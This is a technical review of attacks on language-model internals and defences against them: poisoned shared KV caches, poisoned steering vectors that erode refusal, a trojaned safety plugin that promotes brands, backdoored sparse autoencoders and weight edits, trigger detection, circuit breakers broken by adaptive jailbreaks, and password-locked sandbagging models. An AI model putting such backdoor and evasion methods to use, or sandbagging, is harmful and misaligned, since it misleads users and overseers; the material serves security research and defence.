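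Nearly all the harm fell on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong anyway when asked repeatedly. These made up 11% of the factual questions and accounted for all the harm there. To an operator watching the outputs, the model would therefore look slightly less reliable. But at a rate of 0.31%, a corrupted block that served 100,000 factual questions would produce about 310 extra wrong answers.

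Yamamoto and Matsuura also tested a system prompt that forbade medical advice. At 11 of the 30 places, the flip led the model to refuse as instructed but then make a medical claim, for example that a stiff neck might come from the user's pillow. This happened on only two of the 100 requests, so the effect is much weaker than a jailbreak.

The physical attack would be difficult. It requires GDDR6 memory and customers who share a GPU without hardware partitions. Nobody has shown Rowhammer flips on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, the type in NVIDIA's largest data-centre chips, or placed a flip in a long-lived shared block. Error-correcting memory also catches most flips, though some cloud providers turn error correction off because it reduces speed and capacity. When Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the problem, vLLM's maintainers declined to act because they judged the threat implausible in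 current deployments. However, there is a fix that adds little overhead. In the researchers' earlier tests, computing a checksum for each shared block and verifying it before use detected all 120 simulated flips.

*BlockJack* (2026) describes a fault attack on the table that records which cache blocks belong to which request. Changing an entry in this table can make a victim's request read state that the server computed from the attacker's text, and a related fault exposes the victim's context to the attacker. Such an attack would need only the limited access required for a bit flip, but it would replace the victim's memory with a coherent alternative, as history swapping does.

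### Poisoning the cache through ordinary text

Some serving systems let an attacker influence another user's cache just by sending requests. This depends on when the system reuses stored entries. Under exact-prefix reuse, the system reuses an entry only if the prompt is identical from the start up to that point. The stored keys and values are then the ones the model would have computed anyway, so an attacker gains nothing by planting them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *HIJACKKV* that this form of reuse is secure, but this assumes the server looks up the right entry. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite work showing that two different prompts can produce the same lookup key, in which case one request reads the other's blocks.

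Exact matches are rare, so newer systems, including the commercial system LMCache, also reuse the cache for a passage in the middle of a prompt, even when the text before it differs. The passage might be a company's list of common questions. But a passage's keys and values depend on the text before it. After the first attention layer, each token's residual stream contains information from earlier tokens, and all later keys and values are computed from that stream. Zhang and colleagues found that different preceding text typically changed a passage's keys by about 50% and its values by about 25%, while random noise of around 20% was enough to alter a model's output.

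HijackKV exploits this dependence. The attacker takes a passage that other users are likely to include, places a short string before it, and submits both as a normal request. The server stores the passage's keys and values, which the string has altered. When another user sends the same passage, the server loads the contaminated entries. The victim's prompt contains none of the attacker's text, so a filter that checks it cannot detect the attack. The attacker optimises the string with GCG on a local model to produce a specific wrong answer to a specific question.

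Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 94%. On three models of about 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions, the victim received the attacker's chosen answer 90% to 100% of the time when the server reused the passage unchanged. Replacing the attacker's string with a plain false statement before the passage worked only 23.5% of the time, and replacing it with random tokens never worked. Rewording the victim's question made little difference. Adding 2,048 tokens of unrelated conversation before the question reduced success to about 47%.

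Systems of this kind usually recompute 10% to 20% of the reused tokens, because reusing them all unmodified makes answers worse even without an attacker. On one set of questions, unmodified reuse cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B from 73% to 58%. The table shows how often the attack produced the chosen answer in that setting for three ways of selecting the tokens to recompute.

| Share of reused tokens recomputed | CacheBlend | EPIC | Random selection |
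|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 85% | 94% |
| 30% | 73% | 71% | 65% |
| 50% | 38% | 49% | 31% |

Recomputing more tokens makes the attack less successful but reduces the time saved by reuse. In a further test, recomputing 80% lowered the success rate to 11.5% but took about 3.5 times as long as recomputing 20%. An attacker who expects recomputation can also account for it when optimising the string, which raised success by up to 19%.

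The highest figures assume that the attacker has a copy of the model the server runs. Strings optimised on Llama-3.1 8B produced the chosen answer 32% to 41% of the time on Llama-3.3 70B and two larger Qwen models, and 9% to 18% of the time on two small models. The strings changed the answer in some way much more often, but this is harder to interpret because ordinary cache reuse also changes answers. The researchers ran all the experiments on their own server. The attack also requires the service to share cached passages between users, which an operator can turn off if it accepts more computation.

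Other experimental systems store the cache of a model's earlier reasoning and load it when a similar question comes up. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) presents an attack on these systems through the chat interface. The attacker leads the model to write misleading reasoning that supports a wrong answer, then a short, innocent-looking response that contains that answer. The system discards the reasoning and stores the response with its cache, which the model computed while the misleading reasoning was still in its context.

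The retained text is itself wrong, so it might mislead a later reader even without the cache. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues also computed a cache from the response alone. The cache computed after the misleading reasoning was more effective in every model and task they tried. When the victim asked exactly the question the attacker had prepared for, the attack succeeded 40% to 79% of the time on three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Preparing each example takes about 10 seconds, compared with about 800 for HijackKV, and doesn't require access to the model's gradients.

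The attack succeeded less often when the system had to retrieve the poisoned entry for a different but related question. The success rate was 37% to 46% on one set of programming tasks, 16% to 28% on another, and 20% to 24% on difficult science questions. The science result may not reflect the attack, because the questions have four options and a model guessing at random would pick the attacker's option about a quarter of the time. The programming results are more convincing because success required code with a specific unwanted behaviour. However, the store seems to have held only poisoned entries, and legitimate entries from other users would probably weaken the effect. Zhu and colleagues also filled the store directly. In an earlier, separate test, they obtained suitable pairs of texts by chatting in 91% of trials within 20 requests, but nobody has yet run the whole attack from start to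 finish on a live service.

A popular detector of malicious prompts flagged only 1% of the stored responses. Such a detector looks for instructions, and a response that merely gives a wrong answer contains none. Zhu and colleagues suggest checking all the text that contributed to a cache entry before storing it, including reasoning that the system is about to discard.

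## Attacks hidden in shared vectors and model components

To poison a shared cache, an attacker needs a server that the victim also uses, but an attacker who publishes a tampered file only needs the victim to download it. The victim loads the file for an ordinary reason, such as making a model answer in Spanish, and unknowingly carries out the attack.

### What people share and what they check

People already share steering components in several forms. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* lists ready-made vectors for Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on Hugging Face, and notes that llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, has a built-in option for applying a downloaded vector. Some people instead share the contrast dataset, the paired texts from which users can compute the vector themselves. Research groups also publish sparse autoencoders, such as Gemma Scope and Llama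 Scope, for particular models.

Whole models pass through more hands. Google (2025) describes a chain in which one team trains a model, a second fine-tunes it and a third builds it into an application, with a public or internal hub in between. The teams may work for different companies, and anyone with write access at a handover can change the model.

Users mostly check whether a component works as described. For a steering vector, a careful user might read the contrast texts, recompute the vector from them and try it on a few harmless prompts. For an autoencoder, users usually check how accurately it reconstructs activations. The software adds little protection. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* audited eight steering libraries and found that none verified a signature or hash of the files it loaded, none limited the size of the vectors a plugin could add, and four could execute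 code contained in a file while loading it.

### A poisoned contrast dataset

*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* describes an attack in which the attacker has a copy of an open-weight model and publishes a bundle for it. The bundle contains a contrast dataset, the vector computed from it, a recommended strength and a certificate that lets the user confirm that the vector came from that dataset. The attacker never touches the victim's model or prompts.

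The vector is a difference in means over $N$ pairs of texts. If the attacker rewrites one of the texts that show the trait, from $x_i$ to $\tilde{x}_i$, the vector changes by

$$\frac{1}{N}\big(h(\tilde{x}_i) - h(x_i)\big)$$

where $h$ is the activation at the chosen layer. Each change is small, but the attacker picks rewrites that all push the vector away from refusal. The search replaces words with close neighbours, such as "write" with "describe", and leaves alone the instruction that defines the advertised trait. In a set of 20 pairs, it changed about 120 tokens, or 6% of those it was allowed to change. The honest vectors had been almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, with cosine similarities within 0.10 of zero. After the edits, their similarity to the opposite of that direction was 0.22 to 0.59.

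The researchers poisoned datasets for four traits (Spanish, French, lower-case text and bold text) on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The poisoned vectors made the models answer 20% to 55% of 100 harmful requests. With honest vectors at the same strength, the rate was below 11% in seven of the eight cases and 25% in the other. The lower-case vector on Llama had the largest effect, raising the rate from 4% to 55%. On harmless prompts, the advertised trait appeared about as often as before poisoning, and the two largest changes were increases. Only the lower-case vector for Gemma would have looked suspicious, because even the honest version produced lower-case text just 14% of the time.

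Recomputing the vector does not reveal the attack, since the same poisoned texts give the same poisoned vector. Reading the texts also helps little. Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to look for harmful or tampered entries, flagged 17 of 960 poisoned texts. Eleven of those came from one original, a request to explain a refrigerator to a 10-year-old, in which the search had replaced "refrigerator" with words such as "bartender". An attacker could run the same audit before publishing and discard any flagged texts.

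The paper's defence uses directional ablation to remove the refusal direction from any untrusted vector. This eliminated on average 82% of the extra harmful compliance and changed the frequency of the advertised trait by at most 9 percentage points. The researchers also tried an attacker who kept the similarity below 0.10 to avoid detection. On Llama with the lower-case trait, the only case tested, that attacker's success rate was 5.7%, barely above the honest vector's 4.3%.

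These results are much better than those of Li and colleagues, who applied the same subtraction to ordinary trait vectors and found that most of the vectors' effect on safety remained. The subtraction probably works better here because the attacker searches for overlap with one direction, so most of the harm lies along that direction. Even the more careful attacker maximised this overlap, up to a limit. An attacker who searched directly for harmful compliance might find vectors like those of Korznikov and colleagues, which weakened refusal with almost no overlap. The subtraction would leave such vectors nearly unchanged.

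Testing the poisoned vectors on harmful requests is a simpler check that should work on all of them. The vectors act on every prompt, so a user who tried a hundred harmful requests would see the model answer at least 20 or so. The paper recommends this kind of test, but it would miss a component that behaves well on harmful requests and badly on something the user doesn't think to test.

### A safety plugin that advertises

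*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* builds such a component. The attacker poses as an ordinary developer and publishes a plugin that makes a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. The plugin does this, but it also promotes a brand when someone asks for shopping advice. It contains two vectors and a small controller $G$ that reads the activation $h$ and chooses between them:

$$h' = h + \alpha\big(g\,v_{\text{brand}} + (1-g)\,v_{\text{refuse}}\big), \qquad g = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \lVert G(h)\rVert > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

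The researchers train the controller so that its output is large on consumer questions and small on harmful requests, and set the threshold $\tau$ between the two. They optimise the brand vector to make the model mention the brand, praise it and avoid its competitors.

They tested plugins for six brands on neutral consumer questions and measured refusals on a separate set of harmful requests. The table shows the average of the brand results.

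| Model | Brand mentioned, no plugin | Brand mentioned, with plugin | Refusals, no plugin | Refusals, with plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 31% | 81% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 29% | 94% | 84% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 31% | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 75% | 96% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36% | 77% | 92% | 96% |

The paper counts any mention of the brand as a success, so its reported success rate of up to 97.8% should be compared with the rate without the plugin. For Coca-Cola on Llama-3.1 8B, mentions rose from 26.7% to 97.8%, and the share of those answers with a positive tone rose from 41.7% to 95.5%. That is a large commercial effect, but the unmodified models already mentioned some brands often, and Qwen2.5 7B mentioned Nike 60% of the time without the plugin.

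The refusal vector also masks a side effect of the Coca-Cola vector. When the researchers used the Coca-Cola vector alone on Llama-3.2 3B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 74% to 28%, another example of ordinary steering accidentally weakening refusal. With the refusal vector included, a user who tests the plugin on harmful requests sees an improvement.

The plugin might raise suspicion by making the model refuse some harmless questions. Its formula adds the refusal vector whenever the controller's output is low, which presumably includes many questions about cooking or history. The paper reports refusal rates only for safety-related questions. A user could also find the hidden function by comparing product recommendations with the plugin on and off, but someone installing a safety tool has little reason to do so.

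The attack depends on the plugin format. A file that contains only a vector has no code to control when the vector is applied, so the attacker needs a library that will run the controller. Four of the audited libraries execute code on loading, so a malicious file could do far more harm there than this attack does. Accepting only files of plain numbers would block this plugin, but not a poisoned vector.

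The paper also proposes a defence called Scrubbing, which looks for unusual additions to the activations during a run and suppresses them. It reports that Scrubbing reduces the attack's success by 80%, but gives no results by model or brand and does not report the effect on the plugin's legitimate function. If the 80% is a relative reduction from 97.8%, the brand would appear in about 20% of answers, fewer than the 26.7% without any plugin, which would mean that Scrubbing also suppresses ordinary mentions of the brand. Without more detail, the figure is weak evidence that Scrubbing works.

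### A backdoored sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation into a list of active features, and a decoder, which turns the features back into an activation. Some people use only the encoder, to see which features are active. Others replace the model's original activation with the decoder's output, often after turning a feature up or down. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* describes an attack on people who use the decoder this way.

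The attacker changes only the decoder of an autoencoder made for a known model and layer, then publishes the autoencoder and has no access to the victim's system afterward. To train the decoder, the researchers asked the model to solve programming tasks and include an extra line of code, then adjusted the decoder until the model added the line without being asked. The line prints "Hello World", a harmless stand-in for malicious code. In a second version, the model should add the line only when the prompt gives the year as 2024, not 2023. The researchers tried both versions at every layer of three models, with 139 new tasks for each.

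| Model | Always-on version, median layer | Year-dependent version, median layer | Year-dependent version, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.4% | 9.0% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 87.8% | 10.1% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 88.1% | 14.0% | 68.3% |

The year-dependent columns count a task only if the model behaved as intended for both years. The low medians show that this backdoor is hard to train, but an attacker can publish an autoencoder for whichever layer works. In Gemma, the first ten layers all reached at least 95%. The best-layer figures for Qwen and Llama are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose those layers by their scores on the same tasks.

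Inspecting the features cannot reveal the change, because the encoder is unmodified and gives the same features for any given activation. Reconstruction scores are more informative, but only for some models. One standard score measures how much of its ability to predict text the model keeps when the autoencoder's output replaces the activation. Across three layers of each model, this score changed by about half a point or less in Gemma and Llama. In Qwen it fell by 1.1, 3.7 and 16.3 points, and a user who had the original autoencoder's score would notice the 16.3-point drop.

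A programming test could even favour the backdoored autoencoder over the original. Llama-3.1 8B solved 67.6% of the tasks by itself, a median of 20.1% with the original autoencoder inserted, and 33.8% with the backdoored one. The attacker's training used the model's own answers as targets, which probably repaired some of the damage the original had done.

The researchers propose hashes, signatures and tests of the model with the autoencoder in place, but tried none of them. A test on a handful of programming tasks would expose the always-on version, because the extra line appears in most answers. The year-dependent Gemma version would pass the same test unless a prompt mentioned 2024. The researchers suggest varying details in the prompts that should make no difference, such as dates and formatting. This would catch the trigger they used, but a tester can't try every detail.

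### Behaviour edited into the weights

An attacker can also put a hidden steering effect into the model itself, so the victim needs no plugin. *Concept-ROT* (2024), an early example, edited a small set of weights so that a concept in the model's activations, such as computer science, switched on hidden behaviour that could include answering harmful requests. Unlike a trigger word, a concept leaves no odd string in the prompt for a filter to remove, and a user can trigger the behaviour just by raising the subject.

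Later work has developed the two parts of this idea separately. The trojaned plugin detects a topic in the activations but does not change the weights. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts a steering vector into the weights but activates it with a short, meaningless string. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also studies topic triggers, planted through poisoned fine-tuning data.

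Yin and colleagues' method, SteerEdit, starts with a direction $z$ that points from refusal to compliance, computed by difference in means. It then edits the output matrix of a feed-forward step, as weight orthogonalisation does. If $t$ is the input to that matrix, the change $\Delta$ has to meet two conditions:

$$\Delta\, t_{\text{trigger}} \approx \alpha z, \qquad \Delta\, t_{\text{clean}} = 0$$

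The first condition ensures that the trigger adds the steering vector, and the second ensures that other prompts are unaffected. Both can hold if some dimensions of $t$ are unused on clean prompts. For example, suppose $t$ had three coordinates and the third was always zero on clean prompts. A change that acted only on the third coordinate would not affect those prompts, but a trigger that produced $t = (1, 2, 3)$ would activate it. In a real model, the values in the unused dimensions are only close to zero on clean prompts, so the second condition holds approximately.

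The table shows the share of harmful StrongREJECT requests each model answered, and how much of its score the edited model kept on three general tests.

| Model | Unedited | Edited, no trigger | Edited, with trigger | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.3% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.4% | 2.3% | 53.5% | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9% | 6.3% | 45.7% | 97.2% |

A user who tested the edited Llama-3 on harmful requests would see almost the same refusals as before the edit. The second condition makes the edit hard to notice. Without it, the model answered 63.7% of harmful requests even when the trigger was absent, and kept only 61.2% of its ability.

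Yin and colleagues tried three defences on the edited Llama-3, two of which inspect the input for backdoors and one of which adds a safety reminder to the prompt. The defences cut the success rate with the trigger from 53.5% to between 10.6% and 14.5%, compared with 1.0% for the unedited model. The trigger was probably easy for an input filter to spot because it was a nonsense string at the end of an ordinary sentence. A trigger made of common words, or one based on a topic, would be a harder test.

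### What a signature proves

Several of these papers recommend signing files. A publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, maintains a tool that does this for models of any format or size. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

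Signing works well against someone who alters a trusted publisher's file and passes it off as the original. Google (2023) explains that a tampered model would either fail verification or be traceable to whoever signed it. If users checked signatures, this would stop an attacker from replacing a well-known autoencoder with a backdoored copy. But Google also concedes that a signature "cannot answer every question" about a model, and it would not reveal most of the attacks above. An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset or a trojaned plugin can sign it with a valid key, because the signature only shows that the file is the one the attacker published. Once someone had discovered the attack, the signature would help a platform find the attacker's other uploads.

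An attacker inside a trusted organisation can do more harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders inserted malicious code into a software update while the company was building it. The company then signed the update with its own certificate, and some 18,000 customers installed it. Yin and colleagues assume their attacker has similar access and may be an insider or an intermediary with write access before deployment. They recommend signing model files and controlling access to them. Access control might keep the attacker out, but a signature added after the edit would certify the backdoored model as genuine.

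More detailed records help only if they cover the relevant facts. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) distinguishes claims about how someone made a model, including the inputs and the process, from claims about its properties, such as a benchmark score. The certificate in the poisoned bundle is a true claim about process. A signed claim that the vector had passed a test on harmful requests would have been more useful, and the attacker could not have made it honestly. However, such a claim is limited by what the test can detect, and SteerEdit would pass this test.

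### Looking for the trigger

If a component misbehaves only on a trigger, a buyer or platform needs a way to find the trigger without guessing it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method for searching for it in the weights, without running the suspect model. It subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Most fine-tuning amplifies the same tokens (the rankings from two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78), so the method compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same original model. For a backdoor with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger".

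The top token belonged to the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. But attackers who knew about the method could evade it. When Khilar added the detection score to the backdoor's training as a penalty, the method failed on both trigger designs at every penalty strength, and the backdoors still worked every time. The experiments used models with well under a billion parameters, and the method may not scale to larger ones. Khilar quotes the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, which concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models and much less well on large, complex ones. The method also looks for individual tokens, so it may not detect a backdoor triggered by a topic.

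Other methods run the suspect model and search for inputs that change its behaviour. The best one that Khilar reviews detected 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm.

Some backdoors may be impossible for any method to detect. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who constructs the weights of certain simple networks can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection will detect. Kaneko argues that this proof does not extend to backdoors installed by fine-tuning on poisoned data, because an inspector can reconstruct anything a model can learn that way. Neither the proof nor Kaneko's argument covers SteerEdit, whose attacker calculates the weight change directly instead of training it and uses no cryptography to hide it. Khilar's experiments did not include edits of this kind.

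## Circuit breakers and training against internal perturbation

Developers can block some attacks by checking components before use. They can also train the model so that changing its internal state is less useful to an attacker. Circuit breakers make the internal states that produce harmful answers unusable. Latent adversarial training teaches the model to keep refusing harmful requests while its activations are perturbed. Both looked very strong in their first tests, but circuit breakers did much worse against attacks designed to beat them.

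### Targeting the harmful state

Ordinary adversarial training collects examples of an attack and trains the model to refuse them, which often leaves it vulnerable to other attacks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested a Mistral model trained to resist GCG. It answered 7.8% of harmful requests under GCG but 68.7% under TAP, an automated attack that searches for rewordings of the request.

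Zou and colleagues reason that a model must pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer, whatever prompt or vector led it there. Refusal training makes those states harder to reach, but an attacker who gets past the refusal can still use them. If training makes the states themselves unusable, the developer doesn't have to anticipate each attack. The argument depends on new attacks producing states similar to those targeted in training.

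The main circuit-breaker method is representation rerouting. The original model is frozen, and a copy is trained through adapters, which are small extra matrices in some layers, while the copy's other weights stay fixed. Both models process the same texts from two collections. The harmful set contains answers the model should never write, and the retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

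Let $h$ be the original model's activation at a chosen layer and $h'$ the copy's activation at the same place. On a harmful text $x_s$ and a retained text $x_r$, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h(x_s),\, h'(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r)\rVert_2$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the first loss is large when the copy's harmful states still point the same way as the original's and reaches zero once they are perpendicular. The second loss is the distance between the two models' states on text that should not change.

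Suppose a harmful text gives $h = (3, 4, 0)$ in the original model. Before training, the copy gives the same vector, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If training moves the copy's vector to $(4, 3, 0)$, the cosine is $(12 + 12)/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$, so the loss falls only to 0.96. At $(-4, 3, 0)$, the cosine is $(-12 + 12)/25 = 0$ and the loss is zero. At $(-3, -4, 0)$, the cosine would be −1, but ReLU would still make the loss zero, so training doesn't push the vector any further once the cosine reaches zero.

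The total loss combines the two with weights that shift over the course of training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

where $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the total number of steps and $\alpha$ is a constant. At the start, nearly all the weight is on the harmful set. By the end, each loss has a weight of $\alpha/2$. This order makes sense because the copy begins identical to the original, so at first there is nothing to repair on the retain set.

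The cosine loss pushes a harmful state away from its old direction without specifying a new one. In practice, the model tends to produce incoherent text once the state has moved. Zou and colleagues also tried pushing harmful states towards random vectors, but some of those versions failed to train.

The choice of training text matters for a model that already refuses well. If the harmful set paired each harmful answer with its request, Llama-3 would mostly be in a refusing state while processing the text, and training would disrupt that state instead of the one that produces harmful answers. The researchers therefore removed the requests and kept only the answers. They also added refusals to Llama-3's retain set to preserve its normal way of refusing.

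### The first results

The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3 8B before and after rerouting, using harmful requests from HarmBench and its classifier, with manual checks.

| Attack | Original model | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling, which starts the answer for the model | 84.9% | 3.3% |
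| Embedding attack | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Representation attack, which adds or subtracts directions linked to refusal | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten conditions tested | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Unlike ordinary refusal training, rerouting can act at any token of the answer, not only at its opening. When Zou and colleagues prefilled Llama-3's reply with the opening of a harmful answer, the rerouted model's internal states diverged from the original model's while it was still reading that opening.

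The model lost little general ability. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, fell from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, and its average on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 68.8 to 68.3. But it also refused more often, which a provider with many customers would notice more than the drop in benchmark scores. On WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations that the researchers used to measure unnecessary refusals, the refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

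How well the defence works depends more on the kind of harm than on the kind of attack. Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harmful text and found that each resisted attacks best in its own category. Broad categories such as illegal activities transferred better than narrow ones such as cybercrime. The method also covers only content that a model should never produce. A poisoned cache that causes a wrong answer, or a plugin that promotes a brand, produces text that would be unobjectionable in another context, so the defence has no distinctive harmful state to disrupt.

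### Stronger attacks on the same models

Zou and colleagues' embedding attack could move the input vectors any distance, yet it succeeded only 9.6% of the time. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected a problem with the attack, because in other areas of machine learning an attacker who can change a model's continuous inputs without limit nearly always succeeds.

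Schwinn, who had helped develop embedding attacks, and Geisler used a different optimiser, started the vectors from a meaningful sentence instead of a repeated letter, and examined several answers per request. They did not tune any of these changes.

| Version of the embedding attack | Mistral 7B with rerouting | Llama-3 8B with rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
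| Also checking several answers | 100% | 100% |

The middle row is the fairer comparison with the original test, because those two changes required no extra computation. The last row counts a request as broken if any of 20 answers is harmful. This is the right test for an attacker who can keep trying, but it makes 100% easier to reach. The classifier's errors do not explain the result, because when the researchers read 20 answers it had labelled harmful, they found one mistake, and other answers to that request were harmful.

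The same attack also succeeded on every request with Llama-2 7B, Vicuna 7B and a Mistral model, none of which had circuit breakers, so the test can't show whether rerouting made the attack take more time or compute. It does refute the claim that rerouting gives high robustness to unlimited embedding attacks. Schwinn and Geisler did not retest the representation attack, so the 8.7% in the original table still rests on a single, fairly simple test.

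This result does not show whether rerouting protects a model whose users can send only text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested that case in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, updating its weights based on a score for each prompt it proposed. It succeeded on all the HarmBench requests they tried against circuit breakers. They tested 12 published defences of several kinds, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. They checked the successful attacks by hand.

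A low success rate in a test therefore shows only that those particular attacks failed. They may have failed because no input would produce a harmful answer or because the search for one got stuck, and the rate alone doesn't show which. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The original results are still useful, since many real attackers use whatever jailbreak they find online and never adapt it. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately ignored how much money or skill an attacker would need, so a developer can't infer either from their 100% success rate.

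Ranking attacks on an undefended model can also misrepresent the danger they pose. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) selected attacks on Gemma 3 from a pool of nine, first by their risk score before a defence acted and then by their score after it. The attacks that scored highest before the defence averaged 0.97 before it and 0.57 after. Those chosen by their score after the defence averaged 0.91 before it and 0.87 after. A developer who tested the defence only on the attacks that scored highest before it would have overestimated its effect.

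Some newer defences are tested more rigorously from the start. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a new attacker against each version of a model, defended or not, and tests whether the attacker can make the model follow instructions planted in its input. It also measures whether the model still completes the user's task, because a model that refused everything would resist every attack but be useless.

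### Fixed edits against rerouting

Rerouting can still stop interventions that apply the same edit to every prompt. The best evidence comes from research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) studied models that answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. They tried to recover the hidden ability without the password by changing the models' activations.

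They begin with the difference in means between activations with and without the password, which gives a unit direction $v$ at each layer. They then set the component along $v$ to a chosen value $t^*$:

$$h' = h - (h^\top v)\,v + t^* v$$

They call this grafting. Grafting with $t^* = 0$ is directional ablation. Le and colleagues instead take $t^*$ from runs in which the model has the password, much as the affine refinement of ablation uses the average over harmless prompts. The difference can matter. In one small Qwen model, the component was about −28 without the password and 68 with it, and the model began answering correctly only once the component passed roughly 30. Deleting the direction raises the component only to zero, which is usually not enough.

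On 11 models with ordinary password locks, grafting at a few well-chosen layers recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between locked and unlocked accuracy, about as much as fine-tuning did. Le and colleagues then added representation rerouting to a lock, which disrupted the model's internal states whenever the password was missing. The same graft that recovered 99% of the difference on the plain lock recovered −11% with rerouting, meaning the model did slightly worse than with no graft.

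Several more elaborate interventions also failed. The researchers fitted maps that transform the whole activation, not just one component, and trained a single set of input vectors to use on every question. None of these recovered more than 2%. One map closely reproduced the unlocked activations, including their component along the direction that controls the lock, but had no effect on the answers. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

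The model still had the ability. With the password, its accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of its original ceiling, and removing the rerouting adapter restored the plain lock. Le and colleagues attribute the failure to the adapter, which acts again on every run. A fixed edit can repair the state at one layer, but later layers still contain the training that breaks it. Their results fit this explanation but don't rule out that a better fixed edit would work.

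The defence was weaker on a model that another research group had built and released with the same combination of lock and rerouting. Grafting appeared to recover 89% of the hidden accuracy when the researchers checked only the model's top-ranked answer letter. When the model generated free text, much of it was incoherent, and coherent recovery was 35%, which is far below the result for plain locks but well above zero. A single-token test can therefore miss the damage that rerouting is designed to cause.

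Le and colleagues acknowledge that attacks optimised separately for each input, such as Schwinn and Geisler's, defeat circuit breakers. The two results come from different tasks, but together they suggest that rerouting blocks an attacker who computes a single direction and applies it to every request, but usually not an attacker who can run a new optimisation for each request. Anyone who has the weights can run these optimisations, though doing so takes more computation and some skill.

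### Latent adversarial training

Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers trained on a fixed set of attacks fail against new ones. They argue that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when it searches for new attacks as the model learns, and then only against the kind of attack it searches for. Latent adversarial training searches during training for perturbations to the model's activations.

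Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into two parts. The first part, $f_\theta$, turns a prompt $x_i$ into activations, and the second, $g_\theta$, turns activations into predictions. For each prompt they have a harmless answer $y_i$, usually a refusal, and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}_i$. An inner optimisation plays the attacker. It looks for a small change to the activations that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible:

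$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

An outer optimisation then changes the weights so that the model gives the harmless answer despite that change:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i^*),\, y_i\big)$$

The two steps alternate, so the attacker adapts to the model as the model improves. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the attack small enough that the model could resist it. Without this limit, the attacker could replace the activations entirely, and no weights could guarantee a refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the residual stream at four layers spread through the network, and only at the prompt's tokens.

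Earlier versions were untargeted, meaning the attacker only tried to make the desired answer less likely. The targeted version gives the attacker a specific harmful answer to aim for. In the researchers' comparison, untargeted training did about as well as the targeted version against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

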